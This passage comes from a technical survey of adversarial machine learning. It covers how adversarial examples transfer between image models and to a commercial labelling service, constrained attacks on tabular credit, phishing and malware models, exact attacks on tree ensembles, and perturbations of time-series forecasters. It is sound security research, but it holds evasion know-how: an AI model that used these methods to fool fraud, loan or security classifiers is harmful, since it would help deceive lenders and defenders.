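| Other half, same layer sizes | 5.9 | 43 |
| Other half, different layer sizes | 5.1 | 22 |
| Random noise of the same size, any network | 2.2–2.6 | 2.6–2.8 |

The smallest changes made for a network trained on one half of the pictures raised the error rate of a network trained on the other half only slightly above the roughly 2% it had on unaltered test pictures. Enlarged changes transferred far better than noise, even between networks that shared no training pictures.

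The toy classifier with five input values shows why size matters. Suppose someone trains a second model on similar data and gets the score

h(x) = 1.5x₁ − 1.2x₂ + 0.8x₃ − 2.5x₄ + 1.2x₅ − 0.16.

The second model's slopes differ from the first model's but have the same signs. The second model also accepts the original input, with a score of 0.10. Moving all five values by 0.01 in the FGSM direction lowers the first model's score to −0.025 and the second model's to 0.028, so only the first model rejects the input. Moving them by 0.02 makes both models reject it. A minimal adversarial example stops just past one model's boundary, and another model's boundary may be slightly farther away.

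### Transfer between different kinds of model

Papernot and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples transfer between models that work in different ways. They used neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours. A support vector machine places the boundary as far as possible from the training examples. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input values. Nearest neighbours copies the label of the most similar training pictures.

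A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples built on logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The tree was the easiest model to fool, with error rates of 47.20% to 89.29% depending on which model the examples were built on. The neural network was the hardest, at 0.82% to 38.27%. Combining the models was not a reliable defence, since a majority vote of all five still misclassified 44.14% of the examples built on logistic regression.

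These rates don't rank the surrogates fairly. The attack on the decision tree changed its inputs only about a tenth as much in total as the other attacks did, so its examples were less likely to fool other models.

### Making another model give a chosen answer

An untargeted example only has to make the second model give any wrong label, while a targeted one has to make both models give the same wrong label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested both kinds with 100 ImageNet pictures that five networks all classified correctly. Untargeted examples built on one network fooled each of the others 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples produced the chosen label on another network at most 4% of the time.

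To improve this, they attacked several surrogates at once. For a target label t, the attack looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises

−log(Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x′)ₜ),

where Jᵢ(x′)ₜ is the probability that surrogate i gives to label t, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A change that fools four networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. With four surrogates, the fifth network gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the pictures, depending on which network they held out. Untargeted examples built this way fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time.

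Liu and colleagues then sent their pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. They judged that 76% of the targeted examples built using four surrogate models received labels unrelated to the picture, and 18% received labels close to the target label. For examples built using a single model, the figures were 57% and 2%.

The changes were large. The root mean square change per value was about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale for attacks built on one surrogate and about 30 for targeted attacks built on four. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 keeps it at 8 or below. Examples with a root mean square change below 2 fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly to others.

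*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that the difficulty with targeted examples does not arise for models with only two answers, such as "malicious" and "harmless", which are common in security.

### Transfer to newer networks

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared many attacks under the same conditions in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They used a ResNet-50 to make untargeted adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, and tested them on other networks. The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that each network misclassified. ViT and Swin are transformers, and the last column shows results for an adversarially trained network.

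| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 |
| FGSM, ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 |

Taking ten small steps instead of one fools the surrogate almost every time but makes the examples transfer worse. The extra steps fit the change too closely to the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data. Momentum helps by carrying over part of each earlier step, which steadies the direction. OPS, one of the strongest attacks in the comparison, combines gradients from many transformed versions of the picture, so the change can't depend on exactly how the surrogate responds to one version.

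The choice of attack can therefore matter more than the difference in architecture. Examples made on a ResNet-50 with OPS fool a ViT 90.6% of the time, while those made with the ten-step attack hardly affect it. The adversarially trained network is harder to fool. Its error rate is close to 40% under all three weaker attacks, which suggests that most of those errors would have occurred without an attack.

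Examples also transfer to multimodal models, which take both pictures and text. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) built its examples on versions of CLIP, which served as surrogates for the target models. It reports an average success rate against frontier models of 81.4% with three surrogates and 60.0% with one. An older attack reached 46.2% with three. The new attack took about 245 seconds per picture.

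### Do sparse examples transfer as well as dense ones?

There is little direct evidence. The clearest comparison is in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021), where He, Wang and colleagues worked with convolutional networks on ImageNet. They trained a generator, a network that takes any picture and outputs a perturbation for it, instead of searching for a new perturbation for each picture. One part of the generator selects which pixels to change and another sets how much to change them. During training, a penalty on the number of changed pixels keeps the perturbation sparse.

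All the examples in the next table were made using an Inception-v3 surrogate. The second column gives the largest change allowed to any value on the 0-to-255 scale, and the last three give the percentage of pictures on which the attack fooled each network. GreedyFool is an earlier sparse attack that picks pixels separately for each picture.

| Attack | Limit per value | Pixels changed (%) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
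|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense generator | 10 | 99.9 | 89.0 | 95.9 | 83.8 |
| Sparse generator | 10 | 39.3 | 86.8 | 90.5 | 76.8 |
| Sparse generator | 10 | 14.5 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 29.0 |
| Sparse generator | 10 | 8.0 | 32.8 | 36.0 | 20.6 |
| Sparse generator | 255 | 0.46 | 63.8 | 85.9 | 46.2 |
| GreedyFool, stronger setting | 255 | 0.67 | 15.1 | 26.4 | 11.9 |
| GreedyFool, default setting | 255 | 0.11 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

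When each change must be faint, the examples transfer less well as the number of changed pixels falls. When pixels can take any value, changing about 410 of them (0.46%) works fairly well on all three networks, though not as well as the dense attack. GreedyFool's default setting, which changed only about 100 pixels, fooled the surrogate every time but almost never fooled another network, so success with very few pixels on one model is weak evidence of success on others.

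The generator transfers better partly because it learns from many pictures. When He and colleagues trained a separate generator for each picture, the success rate on the surrogate rose from 61.2% to 87.1%, but on DenseNet-161 it fell from 46.2% to 23.3%. Targeted sparse examples transferred much less often, at most 0.4% of the time when the chosen label was "vulture" and at most 10.4% when it was "bubble".

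More recent transfer rates for faint sparse changes are also low. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, limited the change to each value to 10/255 and aimed to change about 10% of the pixels. Their method trains a generator and, after each pass through the training data, raises the penalty on changed pixels if the generator changes too many and lowers it if it changes too few. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their best version fooled five other convolutional networks 42.1% of the time on average, but five transformers only 13.5%. Attacks that search for changes to each picture separately, including sparse PGD, fooled the surrogate almost every time but averaged at most 20.3% on the other convolutional networks and 6.9% on the transformers. By contrast, *Sparse-PGD* (2024), which introduced that attack, describes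 its transfer success as high.

### Do models learn the same fragile features?

Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation of transfer. If networks behave almost linearly, and models trained for the same task learn similar weights, a change that lines up with one model's weights will also line up with another's. This fits simple models such as the two logistic regressions in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, which learned similar weights from different MNIST pictures of 3s and 7s.

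This explanation fits large networks less well. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to one another. Yet when they followed one network's gradient away from a picture, the decision boundaries of the other networks lay at similar distances. They mapped these boundaries for only one picture, so the result is only suggestive. In a space with about 150,000 dimensions, two nearly perpendicular directions can still be much more closely aligned than two random ones, which may be enough for a large change made for one network to fool another.

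Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute transfer to the data. Two networks trained on similar pictures should learn some of the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses one of these features should affect both. They checked this against their relabelling experiment, in which networks learned from altered pictures with wrong labels. If they are right, a design that learns more from a ResNet-50's adversarial examples should also be easier to fool with them. Among the five designs they tested, those with higher accuracy after this training were more vulnerable to transfer. Nakkiran's examples, built to fool only one network, also fit this explanation, since a new network trained on them learned little about real pictures. However, five designs are a small sample, and a design that resembles a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

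How networks store their features may matter too. In the toy networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, the best attack depends only on the angles between the directions that represent the features, so it is the same for two networks whose directions are rotated copies of each other. The researchers varied how strongly the inputs were correlated, because correlations push separately trained networks towards the same arrangement of features. With independent inputs, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred, and when correlations linked all the classes, 98% did. This is good evidence that sharing an arrangement causes attacks to transfer, but only in very small networks.

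Comparisons with adversarially trained networks complicate the idea that ordinary networks share fragile features. Networks that rely on the same features should be sensitive to similar changes, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found almost no such similarity between ordinary classifiers, and PGD examples transferred weakly between them. Adversarially trained classifiers were more alike, and examples transferred better between them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also argues that robust models make better surrogates. Perhaps the data contain so many fragile features that each ordinary network learns a different selection, while adversarial training leaves fewer to learn.

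### When transfer fails

Adversarial examples often transfer less well between models with different architectures. Song and Jung's best attack, made using a ResNet-50, fooled the closely related Wide ResNet-50 73.8% of the time, but EfficientNet-B6 only 22.4% and Inception-v3 only 13.5%.

Sparse examples that He and colleagues made on a ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 86.0% of the time but Inception-v3 only 25.9%. They suggested that preprocessing may explain part of this gap, because Inception-v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels rather than 224 by 224. Resizing a picture blends neighbouring pixels, which could weaken an isolated change. But examples built on Inception-v3 transferred well to networks that take the smaller size, and neither experiment changed the picture size while keeping the network the same.

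Differences in training data also matter, as the two halves of MNIST showed. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) separated some of these influences in programs that detect faked images. For one attack, transfer depended more on whether two detectors had the same backbone, which is the main part of the network that processes the picture, while for another it depended more on whether they had the same pretraining and training data. An attacker who knows which public model a company started from may therefore have a good surrogate without knowing anything about the company's own data.

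## Does the same thing happen with tables of data and decision trees?

Attackers can also fool models that use tables of data, such as loan applications, hospital records or network traffic logs. But tables restrict attackers in ways pictures don't. A row may have only 28 columns, each with its own units and permitted values, and some columns depend on others.

### Why an image attack does not fit a table

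Suppose a lender's model reads the application below, and an attacker uses FGSM to get it approved. The attack changes every input by 1% of its range. Income ranges from $0 to $200,000 here, so it changes by $2,000.

| Column | Original | After the attack | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $48,000 | $50,000 | None by itself |
| Monthly debt payments | $1,200 | $1,150 | None by itself |
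| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.30 | 0.29 | The new income and debts give 0.276 |
| Length of loan | 36 months | 36.24 months | The lender offers only 36 or 60 |
| Purpose: car, medical | 1, 0 | 0.99, 0.01 | A loan has one purpose |
| Open accounts | 8 | 8.4 | Must be a whole number |
| Past bankruptcies | 1 | 0.95 | Must be a whole number, and comes from a credit bureau |

The model stores the loan's purpose as one number per option, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. This is called one-hot encoding, and it doesn't allow a loan to be 99% for a car.

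An applicant could enter only the new income and debts on a real application. The lender would then recalculate the ratio, so two false statements would change three columns.

A small change can still be noticeable. With a picture, researchers can ask people whether they see the difference. With a table, a loan officer can check each cell of a row against a document, and might notice an income that is $2,000 too high but miss a false loan purpose.

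The number of columns also matters, because small effects add up less over 28 columns than over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture. A dense attack may therefore have to change each column more. A sparse attack could still work well if the model depends heavily on a few columns, but changing three of 28 columns alters 11% of the input, while changing 50 pixels alters 0.1% of an ImageNet picture.

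### How attacks adapt to tables

One approach is to make changes to important columns count for more. Ballet and colleagues did this in 2019 with an attack called LowProFool. As He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, describe it, the attack looks for a change δ that flips the label while keeping

‖δ ⊙ v‖²

as small as possible. Here v holds one weight per column, and ⊙ multiplies each change by its column's weight. The weight is the strength of the column's correlation with the outcome. If income has a weight of 0.4 and open accounts a weight of 0.1, the attack can move open accounts four times as far for the same penalty. The idea is that an expert looks hardest at the important columns. LowProFool leaves out categorical columns, such as the loan's purpose.

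Other attacks build the table's rules into the search. The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) begins with a version of PGD that tries to raise

L(θ, x′, y) − Σᵢ penalty(x′, ωᵢ),

where each ωᵢ is a rule. One rule for web addresses is that the host name can't be longer than the whole address, and the penalty could be the number of characters by which it is too long. After each step, the attack repairs the row to bring it back within the rules. CAA then turns to a slower genetic search, which combines candidate rows and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break fewer rules.

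Kireev and colleagues proposed in 2022 to measure changes by their cost to the attacker instead of by distance. The attacker may make any changes that fit within a budget. A loan applicant, for example, can change the stated purpose of the loan for free but may have to pay for a forged payslip. This measure is also more useful to the lender, who can check whether fooling the model costs a fraudster more than the loan is worth to them.

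None of these measures has an agreed link to what people notice. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used the ordinary ℓ2 distance in *Tabular Bench* because, they point out, researchers had not compared the proposed measures with human judgement or with one another.

### Attacks that obey the rules

Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA on five neural networks designed for tables, using five real data sets. They counted an altered row only if it obeyed every rule. Some rules reflect what an attacker can do. In the network traffic data, for example, the attacker can't reduce the number of connections and can change only 432 of the 756 columns.

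The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the attack, for models with ordinary training. These figures cover only the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or bad loans, so they differ from robust accuracy over all test inputs.

| Data set | Columns | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 28 | 69.5 → 7.9 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 67.4 → 0.4 |
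| Phishing addresses | 63 | 93.6 → 8.9 | 94.4 → 10.8 | 92.5 → 49.5 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |
| Intensive care | 186 | 75.5 → 45.9 | 77.5 → 60.9 | 72.3 → 50.3 | 77.7 → 50.3 | 79.8 → 5.3 |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.8 → 94.1 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 96.0 → 0.0 |
| Malware | 24,222 | 95.0 → 94.0 | 95.0 → 94.0 | 95.0 → 95.0 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 99.0 → 97.0 |

Models with nearly the same accuracy can perform very differently under attack. On the loan data, four of the five networks fail almost completely when attacked, but the fifth, STG, still catches most of the bad loans. STG learns to use only some of the columns, which might help if the attacker can't change those columns, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

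More columns did not make the models easier to fool. The malware models have by far the most, 24,222, and the attack barely affected them. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust, but the attack's search may have been too weak. Most of the columns appear in each rule, which makes valid changes hard to find. Biggio and colleagues did get malicious PDF files past detectors by adding a few keywords.

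The benchmark also compared CAA with attacks that ignore the rules. For models with ordinary training, robustness to one kind of attack did not predict robustness to the other. A lender that compared its models using a standard image attack could therefore choose one that is less robust to attacks that follow the rules.

### How many columns do attacks change?

TabularBench limits the ℓ2 distance to 0.5 but doesn't limit how many columns an attack can change. If each column runs from 0 to 1, the attack can move a single column by half its range, or many columns by smaller amounts.

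TabAttackBench, by He and colleagues, counts the columns that each attack changes. It tests five white-box attacks on logistic regression and three neural networks, using 11 data sets that range from census records to measurements of wine. The attacks are FGSM, PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack, BIM and DeepFool. BIM is similar to PGD but has no random start. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat and repeatedly steps towards its nearest point.

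On the eight data sets with only numerical columns, FGSM, BIM and PGD usually changed 80% to 100% of the columns. DeepFool typically changed 17% to 80%. On the Higgs particle physics data, it changed 17% to 24%, or about five to seven of the 28 columns. The Carlini and Wagner attack changed 5% to 28% of the 50 columns in another physics data set. It failed against logistic regression on two data sets, where it changed no columns.

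Three data sets also had categorical columns. When attacking neural networks, every method except PGD left the one-hot values almost untouched, while PGD changed about half of them. He et al. attribute this to PGD's projection step, but its random start might be enough to explain it. Most one-hot values are 0, so a random start raises about half of them and pushes the rest below 0, and clipping then returns those to 0.

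These attacks are not constrained by a table's rules, and they often needed large changes. The success rates of FGSM, BIM and PGD most often levelled off at an ε of 0.3, or 30% of a column's range, although 0.07 was enough on the Higgs data. At 0.3, a statistical test marked nearly all the altered census rows as outliers. The Carlini and Wagner attack and DeepFool produced rows closer to normal data, with outlier rates of 14% to 46%.

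Success rates vary too much between data sets to summarize in one figure. On data about electricity prices, even the Carlini and Wagner attack, which was unreliable elsewhere, fooled three of the four models almost every time. The benchmark's success rate also counts every wrong answer after the attack, including those on rows the model already got wrong. Logistic regression was only 63.7% accurate on the Higgs data, so an attack that changed nothing would score about 36%. Random noise scored as high as 65.9% in one setting.

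### Decision trees have no gradient to follow

Many models for tables of data are built from decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest combines the predictions of many separately trained trees. Boosted trees, such as those made by the program XGBoost, are trained in sequence, each one to correct the errors of those before it.

Suppose a lender adds up the answers of three tiny trees and approves a loan if the total is positive:

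- If income is below $50,000, add −2; otherwise add 1.
- If income is below $45,000, add −1; otherwise add 0.5.
- If there are fewer than ten open accounts, add 1; otherwise add −1.

An applicant with an income of $48,000 and eight accounts scores −2 + 0.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the lender rejects the loan. Raising the income to $49,000 doesn't change the score, because it crosses no threshold. Raising it to $50,000 increases the score to 2.5, and the lender approves the loan. The score's slope is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and PGD can't use it to find this small change.

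Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found a way to calculate the smallest change exactly. Every income between two neighbouring thresholds gives the same result, so only a finite number of cases matter. In the example there are three ranges of income and two of open accounts, which makes six cases. A real model has far too many to list, so the method turns the problem into a mixed integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

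1. Give each question a variable that is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
2. Require the answers to agree. An income below $45,000 must also be below $50,000.
3. Give each possible end point of a tree a variable, and require exactly one end point per tree to be active, in line with the answers.
4. Require the active end points to add up to a score with the opposite sign.
5. Among all solutions, find the one with the smallest distance from the original row. For an ℓ0 distance, this means the fewest changed columns.

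The solver can also account for a table's rules, such as the requirement that a loan has exactly one purpose. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but the solver handled ordinary tree models in acceptable time. Unlike the attacks on neural networks, the solver proves that no smaller change would fool the model. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses it as the strongest white-box attack on trees.

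### Trees were the easiest models to fool

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on pictures rather than tables. They trained models to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6, then attacked 100 digits that every model classified correctly. Boosted trees and a random forest had error rates of only 0.25% and 0.20%, but they were the easiest models to fool under all four distances tested (ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞).

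The comparison slightly favours the neural network and the support vector machine, because the researchers attacked those with approximate methods that may have missed smaller changes. But for linear models they found the exact smallest change, and the trees were easier to fool than those too. Trees are extremely non-linear, so this result is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples exist only because models behave too much like linear ones.

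The researchers then trained boosted trees on digits with up to 28 altered pixels, adding new examples in each round. The resulting model was the hardest of all to fool by changing a few pixels, but it was easier to fool than the original trees under the other three distances. Training a model to resist changes to a few values can therefore make it more vulnerable to faint changes to many.

The best comparison for trees on real tabular data is in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025), which used CAA on three of the TabularBench data sets. Only the genetic search in CAA works on trees. The table again gives accuracy on the attacked class before and after the attack.

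| Model | Loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| STG neural network | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

The random forest seems fairly robust on loans partly because the search missed many successful changes. Attacking the forest directly left it with an accuracy of 27.5%, whereas loans altered to fool a surrogate, the neural network VIME, left it with only 6.5%.

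### Models that learn from the table they are given

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are tabular foundation models, trained in advance on many artificial tables. A user supplies labelled rows from a new table, known as the context, together with the row to classify, and the model answers without further training. Djilani and colleagues altered only the row to classify, because changing the context would be poisoning.

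The two foundation models were about as easy to fool as XGBoost and much easier than STG, so their broad training gave them no clear protection. Allowing larger changes to the inputs made little difference except on the hospital data. But extending the genetic search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved their accuracy on phishing addresses. The attack had not yet found every adversarial example, so the true accuracy figures could be lower.

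An attacker also doesn't need the exact rows that the model uses as context. Djilani and colleagues built attacks on TabPFNv2 using different rows from the same hospital data, and these reduced its accuracy to 35.4%, close to the 30.8% with the exact rows. The difference was larger on the loan data, where accuracy fell to 32.6% with different rows and 9.2% with the exact ones.

Changing the context can also help defend these models. Replacing rows of the context with adversarial versions, while keeping their correct labels, raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under attack from 9.0% to 41.2% on loans and from 25.2% to 69.4% on phishing addresses. The model's parameters stayed the same.

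These experiments don't compare adversarial changes with random changes of the same size. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does, in tests of TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network traffic datasets. The comparison matters for tables because random noise alone can cause many errors.

### What can a loan applicant change?

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, restricted the attack to values an applicant might plausibly misstate. They used almost 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. The gradient attacks could change four numerical columns: income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as credit cards, and the share of that credit in use. FGSM and PGD could move each column by up to 10% of its range, while DeepFool had no fixed limit.

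A fourth attack, salt-and-pepper noise, randomly set some of these values to their minimum or maximum. It could also change the loan's purpose or the applicant's postcode.

The researchers measured performance with ROC AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen repaid loan as safer than a randomly chosen defaulted one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. PGD gave almost the same results as FGSM. The last column shows results for a model whose training data included 20% FGSM examples.

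| Model | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper | FGSM, after training on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 | 0.947 |
| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.855 | 0.952 |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 | 0.980 |

With ordinary training, the attacks did limited damage. ROC AUC fell to 0.74 in a preliminary test where PGD could change every column by the same 10%, so keeping most columns fixed protects the lender considerably.

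ROC AUC understates the harm, though, because a lender has to decide on each loan. Logistic regression caught 75.8% of defaulters before the attack, 65.0% under FGSM and 56.2% under DeepFool. The transformer's figure fell from 75.9% to 50.5% under DeepFool. Under the gradient attacks, the three models caught between 3% and 33% fewer defaulters.

A change of 10% of a column's range can also be a large misstatement. The highest income in the raw data was $8.7 million, and a tenth of that is $870,000. The researchers removed implausible values before training, but even if incomes stopped at $250,000, an applicant could add $25,000, which is large compared with the median income of $64,000.

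### Why the score rose above normal

After training on FGSM examples, logistic regression scored 0.947 on altered loans, higher than the original model's 0.904 on unaltered ones. An attack should not make defaulters easier to identify. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the columns by a fixed amount, which the retrained model learns to recognise.

The shift helps the model because it seems to occur only in defaulters' applications. Each model correctly classified the same share of repaid loans with and without the gradient attacks, which suggests that the researchers altered only the loans that went bad. In real life, some borrowers who repay their loans also exaggerate their income, so the shift would be a less reliable clue.

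The result also suggests that the altered loans were made to fool the original model rather than the retrained one. Logistic regression is linear, so an attacker who follows a model's gradient can only make a defaulter look safer to that model. If the loans had been altered to fool the retrained model, its score could not have risen above the 0.898 it got on unaltered loans.

The score of 0.947 therefore shows only that the model can detect an old attack. A fair test of whether it can resist a new one would give the attacker the retrained model and let them calculate a new set of changes. The gain was also specific to the type of attack. Training on FGSM examples did not help logistic regression against salt-and-pepper noise, where it scored 0.855.

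The researchers repeated the study on a smaller set of loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender. The neural network was more fragile on this data. Its score fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under FGSM and to 0.545 under DeepFool, which is close to what guessing would score. Training on FGSM examples raised its score under FGSM to 0.811, again above its normal score. The same training only returned logistic regression to about its normal score, at 0.701.

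### How the evidence compares with images

There is strong evidence that attackers can fool models trained on tables. The CAA attack makes only changes that each table's rules allow, yet it still fools most of the loan models, including XGBoost. But the results vary far more between data sets than they do for images, where ordinary classifiers fail almost every time.

There is less evidence for tables than for images that very small changes are enough to fool a model. The most common setting in TabAttackBench, 30% of a column's range, is about ten times the usual ℓ∞ limit for images.

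There is even less evidence on changing only a few values. Neither benchmark limits how many columns an attack can change, so nothing here is equivalent to the image experiments that limit the number of changed pixels. The Lending Club study comes closest, with changes allowed in four columns, and its models still caught most of the defaulters they had caught before the attack.

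## Does it carry over to models of time series?

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a heartbeat trace or a city's hourly electricity use. A time-series classifier labels a whole series, for example as a normal or abnormal heartbeat, and a forecaster predicts the next values.

There are good reasons to expect adversarial examples to carry over from image models to time-series models. Engineers build many time-series models from the same parts, such as convolutional layers and transformers, and also train them by gradient descent. An attacker can therefore backpropagate to a past measurement as easily as to a pixel. Each prediction also depends on many input values, so the effects of small changes to them can add up. A forecaster that takes seven measurements for each of the last 96 hours has 672 inputs, far fewer than an ImageNet picture but many more than a loan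 application with 28 columns. Researchers adapted most attacks on forecasters from attacks on images, according to *Fre-CW* (2025).

Recurrent networks are a partial exception, and they are more common for series than for pictures. They read one time step at a time and carry a summary forward, so the attacker has to trace the gradient back through every step. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes this as inefficient and hard to scale to long series. The difficulty can't be a complete barrier, since engineers use the same calculation to train recurrent networks.

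### How a series differs from a picture

A change is easier to see in a plotted time series than in a photograph. Wang and colleagues changed a single value by 37.72% in a photograph and in a heartbeat recording. The change was hard to spot in the photograph but made an obvious spike in the recording. They call this a toy case, but neighbouring measurements in any smooth series are close together, so one displaced value stands out. Changes to many values can be visible too. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, show FGSM turning a series into a sawtooth.

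An attack on a time series has to change a reading the same way in every input that contains it, a restriction that doesn't apply to separate pictures. A forecasting model's input is a window of recent readings that moves forward one step at a time. If the window covers 96 hourly readings, today's noon reading appears in 96 successive windows, first as the newest value and finally as the oldest. An attack designed for pictures treats each window as a separate input, so it may raise the noon reading by 10% in one window and lower it by 10% in the next, even though the reading was taken only once.

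An attacker who alters the measurement itself or the stored record can't produce such contradictions. One who controls the connection between the record and the model could, but would have to alter the same reading repeatedly, and anyone who compared two windows would notice.

### Fooling time-series classifiers

Time-series classification is the closest match to the image experiments, because the model still outputs a label that an attack can change. In 2019, researchers attacked models trained on 42 data sets from a public archive at the University of California, Riverside. They trained a surrogate model to imitate the target, then trained a second network to alter series so that the surrogate mislabelled them. The targets included neural networks and a nearest-neighbour method that stretches or compresses series in time before comparing them. They found adversarial examples on all 42 data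 sets. This is good evidence that the weakness is widespread, although a model can be vulnerable on every data set and still resist most attacks on each one.

Fawaz and colleagues also attacked time-series classifiers in 2019. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes in the 2019 work transferred between models, so an attacker could use a surrogate here too.

Later work tried to make the changes harder to notice. Wang and colleagues argue that the smallest change isn't always the least suspicious one, because an altered heartbeat may end up looking unlike any normal heartbeat. They measure this with a "camouflage coefficient",

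C = (‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ),

where x′ is the altered series, i its true class and j the wrong label it receives. The average series of each class is m, and d is the typical distance of that class's members from m. If C is below 1, the altered series still lies closer to its true class, relative to how spread out the classes are.

The TSFool attack searches for a time series that the model already misclassifies even though it lies well inside its true class. It then takes the nearest correctly classified series from the same class and moves it towards the misclassified one, stopping just before the predicted label changes. Adding a little random noise then moves it across the boundary. The method therefore depends on the classifier already making such mistakes.

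These experiments mostly test small changes to the input rather than changes to only a few values. *Evaluating Model Robustness Using Adaptive Sparse L0 Regularization* (2024) still described sparsity as an underexplored aspect of attacks on time-series classifiers.

### What counts as a wrong forecast?

A forecast has no label to flip, so most researchers measure an attack's success by how much it increases the forecast's error. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, define an adversarial example as an input whose forecast error is at most ξ before the attack and more than γ after it, where γ is at least as large as ξ. In their experiments, they just report the percentage increase in error.

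How much error an attack adds to a forecast depends on the true value. Suppose a model forecasts 100 and the true value is 104. An attack that lowers the forecast to 97 raises the error from 4 to 7. If the true value were 92, the same attack would reduce the error from 8 to 5.

A real attacker has to act before the true value is known. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, deal with this by treating the model's original forecast as if it were the truth and pushing the new forecast away from it. They then score the damage as

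(error after the attack − error before) / error before.

A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means that the error doubled.

An attacker can also aim for a particular false forecast. Zhang and colleagues build these targets from the original forecast x̂, setting the target for future step τ to

a · x̂_τ + c(τ).

With a = 2 and c = 0, the attacker wants a forecast twice as high. With a = −1, the attacker wants a mirror image in which rises become falls. With a = 1 and c(τ) = bτ, the target drifts steadily away from the original forecast. The score for these attacks is the fraction of the gap between the original forecast and the target that the attack closes. Measuring success this way requires no knowledge of the future, and it is often closer to what an attacker would want, because someone who profits when a forecast is too high gains nothing from one that is too low by the same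 amount.

### Small changes that agree across windows

Early attacks on forecasters did not account for the overlap between windows. In 2020, Mode and Hoque applied FGSM and its multi-step version, BIM, to convolutional and recurrent forecasters. Su, Bao and Zhang credit them with showing that such attacks work on forecasters and transfer from one forecaster to another, but point out that the attacks in this line of work alter each window separately.

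Their own attack gives every measurement one change, which stays the same in all the windows that contain it:

1. Run the forecaster on every window and compute the gradient of its error with respect to each value.
2. For each time step, add up the gradients from all the windows that include it.
3. Combine the total with those from earlier rounds, and move the value by 1% of its size in the direction that raises the error.
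4. Repeat ten times, so that no value moves by more than 10%.

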